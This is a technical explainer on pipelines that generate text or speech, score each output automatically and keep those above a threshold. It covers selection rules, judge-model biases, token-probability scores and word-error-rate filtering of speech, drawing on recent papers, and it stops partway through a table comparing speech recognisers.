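# Self-evaluating generative pipelines: filtering generated text and audio by an automatic quality threshold

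## How a generate, score and select pipeline works

A self-evaluating generative pipeline is a program that draws candidate outputs from a generative model, scores each one automatically, and keeps those whose score reaches a threshold. The generator is the model that produces the candidates, such as a language model that writes text or a speech model that reads a script aloud. The evaluator is the model or program that scores them, and in self-evaluation it is the generator itself or a closely related model. The filter consists of the evaluator, the threshold and the rule for choosing among the candidates that pass.

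Generators sample their outputs partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good result one time and a poor one the next. At high volume, nobody can read or listen to every output, so a filter checks them automatically. An output is acceptable if the people whose judgement matters would accept it, regardless of its score.

### The loop

Suppose a speech model has to read out a twenty-word announcement. The pipeline generates one recording, transcribes it with a speech recogniser, and calculates the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the target text. A single wrong word gives a WER of 1/20, or 5 per cent, so the recording fails if the limit is 2 per cent. The pipeline can then generate another recording from the same prompt, have the generator revise the failed one, or stop.

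In pseudocode, for a score where higher is better (with WER the comparison flips):

```
function run(prompt, threshold, max_attempts, revising):
    feedback = none
    for attempt in 1 .. max_attempts:
        candidate = generate(prompt, feedback)
        score, critique = evaluate(prompt, candidate)
        if score >= threshold:
            return candidate
        if revising:
            feedback = (candidate, critique)
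    return nothing
```

Without the cap on attempts, the loop would run forever on any prompt that the generator can't handle or for which the evaluator rejects every output. The designer also has to decide what the pipeline does when it reaches the cap. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) allowed up to ten attempts per problem and kept the final attempt if the evaluator had accepted none. That suits an experiment that needs an answer to every problem, but a pipeline that publishes its outputs under the same rule will publish some that its own filter has rejected. The version above returns nothing, so someone has to decide what the user gets instead.

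### Four selection rules

The pseudocode stops at the first candidate that passes the threshold. This saves compute, since an easy prompt may need only one attempt, but the pipeline can return a candidate that barely passes when another attempt might have produced a much better one.

Best-of-N selection uses more compute because the pipeline generates N candidates and keeps only the one with the highest score, with or without a minimum. The evaluator can also compare candidates instead of giving absolute scores. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write N stories for a prompt, compare every pair, and keep the story that won most often. That takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight stories. This kind of ranking finds the best candidate but doesn't show whether it is good enough, so a pipeline that must be able to reject every candidate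 also needs a minimum score.

A third option is to keep every output above the threshold, which makes sense when the aim is a collection of outputs rather than a single answer. In *I-SHEEP* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes instructions and responses, scores each pair for quality and discards those below a threshold. Each round trains the original base model afresh on the remaining pairs, and the resulting model writes the next round's data. The first round starts from 10,000 pairs. One variant replaces the model's quality scores with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions, and drops every pair with a perplexity above 50.

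A pipeline can also use the evaluator's feedback to revise the candidates. Anthropic described a loop like this for web design in a 2026 engineering post. An evaluator model opened each page in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and sent a written critique back to the generator. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the post's author regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so it seems wise to store every version and choose among them at the end. The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs, which began to look alike when the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". In a later version of the loop, for whole applications, each criterion had its own hard threshold, and the work was sent back if it failed any of them.

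*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls independent draws "parallel scaling" and stepwise revision "sequential scaling". Independent draws can run at the same time, and a bad one doesn't affect the others. A revision keeps any errors in the previous version that the critique missed.

### How close the evaluator is to the generator

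The generator and evaluator are closest when the same model rates its own output in the same conversation. The model's input then still contains everything that led up to the output, including any mistaken reasoning. A fresh context removes that history. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) defines a version in which a new session of the same model receives only the finished work and a standard review prompt.

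How much a fresh context helps seems to depend on the task. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models' ratings of their own code separated working from broken patches better in a fresh context. The AUROC (the chance that a random working patch outscores a random broken one) was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 within the same reply and 0.92 in the next turn. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and found a much smaller difference. On F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, fresh-session review scored 28.6 per cent, not significantly better than the 27.1 per cent for a single review in the original session. The fresh session found only about a quarter of the planted errors. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for fresh-session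 review, but it disappeared after Song averaged all runs and excluded one with unverifiable records. A second review in the same session did significantly worse, at 21.7 per cent.

A judge given a fresh context can still be misled if that context includes the generator's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that this reasoning misleads a judge in much the same way whether the judge is the generator or a separate model. Using a separate model as the judge therefore loses part of its benefit if that model also receives the full reasoning.

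Another model of the same family, such as a smaller or larger one from the same series, is further from the generator than the same model in a fresh context, and an unrelated model is further still. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped most when the evaluator came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. One possible explanation is self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other judges do. The evaluator's ability also matters. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the planted errors and found that a lightweight model from another developer reviewed no better than the generator's own model. One fresh same-model review plus one by a different model caught 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two same-model reviews. However, the mixed pair did not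 significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from its being different.

A program is the scorer least like the generator, because it has none of a language model's biases. Its errors come from rigid rules. V and colleagues give the example of a checker that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measured such errors in programs that compare mathematical answers with a known solution. On one class of equivalent rewritings, one program wrongly rejected 50.0 per cent and another 4.4 per cent. Wrong answers that were off by one still passed 16.0 per cent of the time.

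Language models can also write the checking programs, but errors are then more concentrated in particular programs. In *VerifierBench* (2026), programs that rejected every test case of their task, good and bad alike, produced 87.9 to 96.0 per cent of each model's false rejections. Testing each program on a few outputs known to be good would expose this fault before the program was used in a pipeline.

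### Scoring with and without a reference

A reference-aware evaluator compares the output with a known target, such as the text a speech model was given to read or the correct answer to a sum. A reference-free evaluator uses only the output and perhaps the prompt. Either kind can be a model or a program.

A speech pipeline already has a reference to check the recording against, because the generator's input is the text to be read. A short story has no such reference. Checking against a reference is narrower and usually more dependable, but it covers only what the reference contains. A recording can have a word error rate (WER) of zero and still have a voice that listeners would not tolerate. Naturalness has to be judged without a reference, so the reliability of that judgment depends on the evaluator.

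### Counting the errors

Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, of which people would accept 60. A filter then sorts them like this:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter accepts | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Filter rejects | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of all candidates that pass, 58 per cent. The true acceptance rate is the share of acceptable outputs that pass, 48/60 or 80 per cent, and the false acceptance rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that pass, 10/40 or 25 per cent. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable, 48/58 or about 83 per cent. Lu and colleagues subtract the generator's success rate from precision and call the difference verifier gain, which is about 23 percentage points here.

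Precision depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. If p is the share of acceptable outputs, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If the same filter is used with a weaker generator that produces only 20 acceptable outputs in 100, it passes 16 good outputs and 20 bad ones. Precision falls to 44 per cent, although T and F are unchanged. The formula also implies that filtering raises quality only if T is larger than F. An evaluator that rejects 90 per cent of outputs at random therefore doesn't raise quality, because its T and F are equal.

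Lu and colleagues argue that, with unlimited redraws, the share of correct final answers approaches the filter's precision. In their experiments, this prediction fitted better at ten attempts than at three. The prediction strictly holds only for a single prompt or for prompts of similar difficulty. For example, suppose that 90 per cent of draws are acceptable for an easy prompt and 10 per cent for a hard one, with T and F as above. Pooled over equal numbers of draws from both, precision is 76 per cent. If the pipeline redraws until each prompt has one accepted output, the expected share of acceptable results is 61 per cent, because the hard prompt now supplies half of them. A precision figure from a pooled test can therefore overstate how well a pipeline performs when it has to answer every request.

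The effect of a scoring error depends on how the output is used. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data selection, which picks the examples a model trains on, from inference refinement, which improves outputs without changing the model. When the pipeline releases outputs to people, a false acceptance gives a reader or listener a bad output. A false rejection usually means the pipeline has to generate another candidate, or return no answer if it has reached its limit on attempts.

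A single bad example among thousands does little damage in training data, but if the evaluator misses the same fault every time, the model learns it. False rejections can also do lasting harm. If the filter keeps rejecting good recordings in one regional accent, the next model will have less of that accent to learn from, and the precision figure will not reflect this loss.

### Is checking easier than producing?

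Self-evaluation assumes that a model can recognise better work than it typically produces. Motwani and colleagues formalise this by defining G as the expected quality of a single output and V(N) as the expected quality of the output the model picks from N of its own. The model has a generation-verification gap if V(N) is greater than G for some N. In their test with two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, the self-chosen stories beat single draws more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the stories, so the result is evidence that two models agree about stories and only indirect evidence of what readers prefer.

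The assumption is safest for puzzles such as Sudoku. Filling in the grid can take a long search, while checking a finished grid means going through its rows, columns and boxes once. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from filtering on puzzles and mathematics than on questions of knowledge. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also supports the assumption for difficult mathematics, finding that models correctly judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions than they had written correctly. This comparison slightly favors evaluation, since an evaluator that rejected every step would also score higher than the generator on a solution with mostly wrong steps.

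Evaluation is less clearly easier than generation for factual recall, because checking a claim about a country's capital takes much the same knowledge as naming the capital. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. With too little exposure the models could do neither, and with enough they could generally do both. When the researchers then replaced an answer in the training data with a new one, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. An evaluator in that condition would pass outdated claims along with current ones.

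Open-ended writing is difficult for a different reason, which is that borderline outputs are hard to judge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generation gets easier as the number of right answers grows, since the generator needs to produce only one of them, while the evaluator still has to distinguish borderline successes from borderline failures. For example, many different paragraphs would be acceptable as a product description, and a competent model will often write one on its first attempt. The pipeline's threshold also has to separate paragraphs that are barely acceptable from those that fall just short, which is harder.

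## Scoring generated text

A pipeline that generates text needs a numerical score to compare with its threshold. A program can compute one by checking fixed properties of the text, or a language model can produce one by grading the text, comparing it with another text, or estimating how likely it is to be right. These scores differ in the resources they require and the errors they fail to reflect, and some give the designer much finer control over the threshold than others.

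### Checks by program

A program can count words, check that the output is in the required format, search for banned phrases, or run generated code against a set of tests. These checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time. It makes sense to run them first to avoid using a model to evaluate outputs that are already unusable.

Rule-based checks miss anything the programmer didn't write a rule for. Code can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that no test covers, and a product summary can have the right length and format while describing the wrong product.

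### Grading against a rubric

For qualities that no simple rule captures, the pipeline can use a judge model, a language model prompted to evaluate the output. The prompt contains the output and a rubric, which lists the criteria and the marks available for each. Judging takes one model call per output, or one per criterion if the judge marks them separately.

Suppose the generator must write a 150-word summary of an electric kettle for a shop's website. The rubric gives up to two points for each of five items, and the threshold is 8 out of 10.

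| Item | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Has 140 to 160 words | 148 words | 2 |
| States capacity, power and warranty | All three present | 2 |
| Explains who the kettle suits | Recommends it for small households | 2 |
| Uses plain language | One unexplained technical term | 1 |
| Avoids exaggerated claims | None found | 2 |
| Total | Accepted | 9 |

The summary passes, but it gives the capacity as 1.7 litres when the manufacturer's specification lists 1.5. The second item covers only whether a capacity appears, and no other item concerns accuracy. Adding an accuracy item would help only if the judge also received the specification. The item should be a requirement separate from the total score, because if it only added two points to the total, an otherwise perfect summary with the wrong capacity would score 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, and still pass a threshold of 80 per cent.

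Unequal weights are another solution. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a rubric for short factual answers that gives correctness a weight of 0.60, faithfulness 0.20, completeness 0.15 and clarity 0.05, so an answer with no marks for correctness can't score more than 40 out of 100.

The layout of the rubric can also change the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a rubric in one fixed order with rankings balanced across several orders. Even for the least biased judge, the top-ranked candidate differed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases, and in those cases a best-of-N pipeline would have returned a different output.

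### Why coarse grades make poor thresholds

Judge models tend to give similar grades to outputs of different quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Grades typically fell between 7 and 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and some of the largest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. One of them, Qwen2.5 70B, gave both responses the same grade in about 44 per cent of pairs.

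To see what this does to a threshold, suppose that a judge grades 1,000 outputs as follows:

| Grade | Outputs | Acceptance rate if this is the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 9 | 300 | 35% |
| 8 | 450 | 80% |
| 7 | 150 | 95% |
| 6 or lower | 50 | – |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 cuts the acceptance rate from 80 to 35 per cent. If the best balance between good and bad outputs lies between those rates, the designer can't reach it, because the filter can't separate the better 8s from the worse ones.

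The grades are also unstable. Girrbach's team had each judge grade every response ten times with random sampling, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Because so many outputs score 8 or 9, a one-point change often reverses the filter's decision.

A scale with more steps may not solve the problem, and it can shift the grades. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same outputs on 13 numeric scales and converted the grades to a range of 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2 per cent of grades differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points. Switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 20 per cent of the grades for instruction following by more than 10 points, a larger shift than rounding to a coarser scale can explain. Tasks that required judgement were more sensitive to the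 scale than tasks with a checkable answer. A threshold of 4 out of 5 therefore can't simply be converted to 80 out of 100.

Changing the judge or the prompt can also shift the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems grades near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. Rewording the prompt shifted the GPT-OSS grades but barely changed the ranking of solutions (rank correlations were above 0.9 with 64 grades averaged per solution). A new prompt may therefore need a new threshold even if the judge ranks the outputs just as well.

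One simple remedy for bunched grades is to show the judge how to use the scale. *Taming Variability* does this with three graded examples in the prompt, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the range.

### Finer scores from token probabilities

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they calculate a probability for every possible token before choosing one. When a judge writes "8", it may have assigned 60 per cent to 8 and 30 per cent to 9. The written grade discards this information, but the pipeline can recover it by calculating the expected grade:

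expected grade = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k),

where k runs over the possible grades and p(k) is the probability of each. Suppose that two summaries both receive a written 8:

| | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Expected grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.20 |
| Summary B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7.75 |

A threshold of 8.0 now separates them. The score is also the same on every run, apart from small numerical differences, because it doesn't depend on which token the judge samples. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that an expected value preserves more of the judge's assessment than its most likely grade does. The expected value still loses some information, since a judge certain of an 8 and one split evenly between 6 and 10 produce the same score.

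The same idea works for a yes/no question such as "Is this summary acceptable?". The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the probability of either answer:

P(yes) = p(yes tokens) / (p(yes tokens) + p(no tokens)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72, "Yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.13, P(yes) is 0.82/0.95, or about 0.86. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of this score that loses most of the score's ranking information. Either calculation needs only one short answer from the judge, so it takes no more compute than a written grade.

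Girrbach and colleagues tested both scores on ten sets of response pairs. Expected grades raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 76 to 80 per cent, while P(yes) gave 75. The difference was larger when the judge ranked many responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-N. The correlation between Llama's ranking and a ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 with written grades to 0.45 with expected grades. But for Qwen3 14B it fell from 0.40 to −0.15, although P(yes) still worked for that model. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, failed with both methods because it didn't follow the prompts. It seems wise to test a judge's token probabilities before building a filter on them.

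P(yes) values also cluster, with most close to 0 or 1. They still rank the outputs, but the useful threshold may be 0.995 rather than 0.5. Converting them to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), spreads them out, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that read both images and text, assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any grade missing from that list. If the judge explains itself before grading, the program must find the digit that gives the grade, not another one such as the 2 in "Step 2". The study searched for the digit after "Score:". Some models split "10" into two tokens, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. A scale that stops at 9 avoids this problem.

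### Comparing outputs with each other

Pairwise comparison doesn't use a grading scale, so it can rank two outputs that would both receive an 8. The pipeline still needs a minimum score to reject the better output when both are poor.

A pipeline can also run the generator several times on the same question and score each answer by the share of samples that agree with it. This requires no judge. Suppose eight samples give "0.5" three times, "1/2" twice and "0.25" three times. If the pipeline treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal, they score 5/8. Otherwise, "0.5" ties with the wrong answer, "0.25", at 3/8.

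Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, found that such voting became much less accurate as the equivalence check made more errors. They also point out that voting ignores the reasoning behind each answer. They instead trained a small network that scores all the candidates together, using the generator's internal representations of them. This improved accuracy by up to 6 per cent when choosing among 64 answers. The network scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model prompted to pick the best one.

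Agreement between outputs is most useful for questions with short answers. Two good product summaries will rarely match word for word, so the pipeline would have to compare their individual claims. If the generator makes the same mistake every time, that mistake gets a perfect agreement score.

### The generator's own likelihood

The cheapest model-based score is the probability that the generator assigned to its own text, which it calculates anyway while writing. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes this kind of score as the log-probability of the output given the input. Every token adds a negative number, so long texts get low totals. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative average:

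perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token)).

Text with low perplexity is often fluent, but it can repeat a common misconception. An unusual phrase raises perplexity, but it may be what a good advertisement needs.

The I-SHEEP experiments, which used models from 2024, compared perplexity with written grades for selecting training data. Liang and colleagues prompted the model as "a strict scoring expert" to grade its own instruction–response pairs from 1 to 10, once for quality and once for how well the response followed the instruction. They used a threshold of 8. After each round of training, they tested the model on IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, so these results don't depend on another model's grading.

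For the largest model, Qwen-1.5 72B, the methods gave similar results after one round. After three rounds, the model met all the requirements of 41.2 per cent of prompts when it had graded its own data, 37.5 per cent without self-grading and 33.3 per cent when its data was selected by perplexity. Stricter thresholds generally gave better results in the third round, though the researchers considered any threshold from 6 to 9 workable.

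The self-grading was useful despite some obvious mistakes. In one published example, the model was asked to remove the spaces from a sentence. It repeated the sentence with its spaces, added a version that still contained a space, and gave itself 10 out of 10 for following the instruction. But it gave the same response 1 out of 10 for quality, which shows why it helps to ask for the two scores separately.

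### Stated confidence and internal signals

A pipeline can also ask the generator how confident it is, which requires one more short reply. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities and with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one.

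Token probabilities and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. In the yes/no check, Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Filtering on this check would therefore raise the share of right answers only from 75.5 to about 82 per cent.

A stricter cut-off might do much better. The researchers estimated that the underlying scores for right and wrong answers were 1.67 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, as this measure assumes, a cut-off halfway between them would accept about 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, giving a precision of about 92 per cent. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show that a written yes or no can hide how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. P(yes)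 lets the designer move the cut-off, and a later section explains how to choose it from human labels.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, at the line break directly after each answer. The probe predicted whether Gemma would later confirm the answer, not whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of the other signals. Among wrong answers only, token probabilities predicted the verdict no better than chance (0.481), and stated confidence reached 0.737. The probe reached 0.958 in one analysis of these errors and 0.892 in another.

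The line break comes before the question about correctness, so the model had already encoded an assessment of its answer before being asked for one. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averaged ones, which removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74 per cent of that ability. Removing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the end of the answer carries the same information.

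Answering a second time raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence and token probabilities couldn't predict whether the new answer would be correct. The probe did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614. The main findings also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

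For many pipelines, P(yes) may be a good enough substitute for a probe. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which are available without access to the model's activations.

### Length, position and tone

Judge models can also favour a text for its length, position or confident tone, which have little to do with its quality. Self-preference depends on which model wrote the text, but these biases can affect any text.

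*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right on 85 per cent of the first kind of pair and 65 per cent of the second has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

Recent measurements disagree about how strongly model judges favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but warns that results might differ with other rubrics and tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a different measure and compared answers with expanded versions. Three of its five judges favoured the longer version (0.24 to 0.44), while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All five usually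 chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. The two results are compatible if padding misleads some judges more than ordinary differences in length do.

Enforcing a narrow range of lengths in code before grading removes much of the opportunity for this bias. *Taming Variability* shows the judge only the first sentence or final answer, cut to at most 16 tokens, but this is practical only for short factual answers. General fixes are less dependable. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of judge and bias-reduction strategy on MT-Bench, and only two gave statistically significant improvements after correction for multiple comparisons.

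Position bias can decide a large share of pairwise comparisons. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs, ranging from 42.1 per cent for a Qwen judge to 78.8 per cent for a Gemma judge. Some of these reversals may be random, but the study estimates that about 88 per cent of the Gemma judge's choices simply followed the first position when it saw each pair in only one order.

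The direction of position bias can differ between tasks even for the same model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries and found 329 comparisons affected by order. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 of them, and whichever came first both times in 27. A designer therefore has to measure position bias on the pipeline's own task, because a correction based on another task could make the bias worse.

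The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of comparisons, from 28 to 56 for eight candidates, and leaves more ties. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained probes on the judge model's activations to predict from a single comparison whether swapping the order would change the verdict. For all four judges, the probes beat predictions made without the activations. A pipeline with access to the activations could repeat only the comparisons whose verdicts seem likely to change. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* recommends randomly shuffling the items within a rubric as sufficient if the only aim is to agree better with human ratings.

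A confident tone can raise a grade even when the content stays the same. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models assess job interview answers that differed only in how much they hedged. Llama 70B described 5 of 11 confident answers as showing exceptional competency or deep understanding, but described none of the hedged ones as showing clear understanding. A filter with this bias would score a product summary that states a doubtful claim firmly above one that hedges it.

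The wording of the judge's prompt can reduce the effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates sound more assertive and measured how far the verdicts shifted toward it. The shift in probability was 0.04 to 0.11 with the ordinary prompt, at most 0.02 with the best alternative, and 0.08 to 0.14 with one meant to structure the judge's reasoning.

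## Scoring generated speech, music and sound

Most text scores can't be applied directly to a recording. The pipeline can use a transcript to check the words of a speech recording, but to judge how a voice or a piece of music sounds, it needs models that process the audio itself. Some of those models produce scores that match listeners' judgments only weakly.

### The speech round trip

The filter compares a transcript of each recording with the target text and rejects the recording if its word error rate (WER) is above a limit. Extra words count as errors, so a voice that keeps repeating itself can push the WER above 100 per cent.

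Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the target is "Train twenty-one to Leeds leaves from platform four at noon", which has ten words if "twenty-one" counts as one.

| Recording | Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A, a correct reading | Train twenty-one to Leeds leaves from platform four at noon | None | 0% |
| B, which drops the last word | Train twenty-one to Leeds leaves from platform four at | One missing | 10% |
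| C, a correct reading | Train 21 to Leeds leaves from platform four at noon | One wrong | 10% |

The filter rejects both B and C, although a listener would find nothing wrong with C. C fails because the recogniser wrote the number in digits and the comparison treated "21" as a wrong word. Some comparison programs split words at hyphens. The target then has eleven words, "21" counts as one wrong word and one missing word, and the WER of C rises to 2/11, or 18 per cent.

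The usual remedy is to normalise both texts before comparing them, by converting them to lower case, removing punctuation and writing numbers in one form. This works for "twenty-one", but a program can't always determine whether "1900" is a year, a quantity or a time. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found that normalisation barely changed the WER for prompts with numbers and dates, lowering it from 15.5 to 14.3 per cent. The paper concluded that WER couldn't measure how reliably a model reads numbers, and left these prompts out of its main results. A pipeline that reads out prices or dates may need a separate check that compares the numerical values.

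WER also gives every word the same weight. If a recording of a 50-word medicine leaflet leaves out the word "not", its WER is only 2 per cent. WER can miss mispronunciations too, because recognisers use the surrounding words to identify unclear ones and may transcribe a mispronounced word correctly.

A designer can measure how often the recogniser alone causes a rejection by running the same check on verified human recordings. Asaria's team didn't do this, so the recogniser may have caused some of the failures they counted.

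### Redrawing failed recordings

Many current speech generators are language models that predict short codes for sound instead of words. A decoder called a neural codec then turns the codes into audio. Such a model can read a sentence well on one attempt and fall silent, stop early or repeat a syllable on the next. Asaria and colleagues measured how many prompts still fail when the pipeline draws several recordings and keeps the best one. They counted a recording as a catastrophic failure if it met any of these conditions:

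- it had fewer than 25 speech tokens, the codes that the model generates
- its transcript, from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, had at most one word
- its WER was above 0.5.

This rule catches only recordings that are plainly broken. A recording with four wrong words in ten would pass, so a pipeline that publishes its recordings needs a much lower limit. From each set of N recordings, the researchers kept the one with the lowest WER, ignoring silent and very short recordings. A prompt counted as a failure only if all N recordings failed.

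The tests covered four open models. The hard set in the table has 26 prompts, including long sentences and tongue-twisters. The other rows use 120 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Generator and prompts | 1 recording | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llasa-1B, hard set | 26.9% | 15.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Llasa-1B, LibriSpeech | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Orpheus-3B, LibriSpeech | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
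| CSM-1B, LibriSpeech | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Llasa-3B, LibriSpeech | 10.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% | – |

Llasa-3B was the only model that still failed on some prompts. The researchers had set a tighter limit on its output length, which may have cut off some longer recordings, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less reliable.

The zero failure rates also need caution. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval at 3/n after n trials without a failure. The paper sets n to 156, the number of recordings in the hard set, and gets a limit of 1.9 per cent. But the failure rate counts prompts, not recordings, and the rates in the first row match 7, 4, 1 and 0 failures among 26 prompts. With n = 26, the limit is 11.5 per cent. For the LibriSpeech zeros, counting prompts gives a limit of 2.5 per cent instead of the paper's 0.8.

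Generating another recording helps only if the generator can sometimes read the prompt correctly. Only 2 of 10 prompts with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist" produced a faithful recording within three attempts. Generating many more recordings for the other eight would waste compute. Respelling the rare word phonetically in the prompt might work better.

Drawing four recordings for every prompt takes about four times as much compute as drawing one. To avoid this cost, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the best recording for each training prompt, hoping that a single attempt would then be enough. The results of this distillation were mixed:

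- On the hard set, Llasa-1B's failure rate for single recordings fell from 19.9 to 9.6 per cent. (The starting rate is lower than in the table because it comes from a larger set of recordings.)
- On LibriSpeech, Llasa-1B stayed at 5.8 per cent.
- Orpheus-3B got worse, from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent, and so did Llasa-3B, from 10.8 to 14.2 per cent.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of accepted and rejected recordings. This gave a failure rate of 8.3 per cent on the hard set, too close to 9.6 per cent to show a real difference. Repeating the process for three rounds, with new recordings from the updated model each time, gave the lowest rate, 1 failure in 78 recordings. The researchers consider this only a promising direction, since it was the best of many conditions on a small test. Each result also comes from a single training run.

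The paper calls its best-of-N results upper bounds because the evaluator has access to the target text. That seems overcautious, since a text-to-speech pipeline always has the text. A bigger concern is that the same recogniser selected the recordings and counted the failures.

### Selecting with one recogniser and testing with another

Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, measured how much this matters. They used F5-TTS, an open speech generator, to produce several recordings of each of 1,127 sentences. One recogniser selected the recording with the fewest errors in words and characters. Three other recognisers, one each from the Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families, then measured the WER of the selected recordings.

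The best recogniser for selecting recordings depended on which recogniser was used to test them. With three recordings per sentence and Whisper as the test, selecting with a compressed version of Whisper gave a word error rate of 1.88 per cent, and selecting with wav2vec 2.0 gave 1.99 per cent. With a larger wav2vec 2.0 model as the test, the rates were 1.45 per cent for compressed Whisper and 1.41 per cent for wav2vec 2.0. With HuBERT as the test, both rates were 1.74 per cent.

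The next table shows what share of the possible improvement each selector achieved. The possible improvement is the WER of the first recording minus the WER if the test recogniser had picked the best of the three. With Whisper as the test recogniser, these WERs were 2.04 and 1.42 per cent.

| Recogniser that selected | Tested by Whisper | Tested by wav2vec 2.0 | Tested by HuBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
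| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
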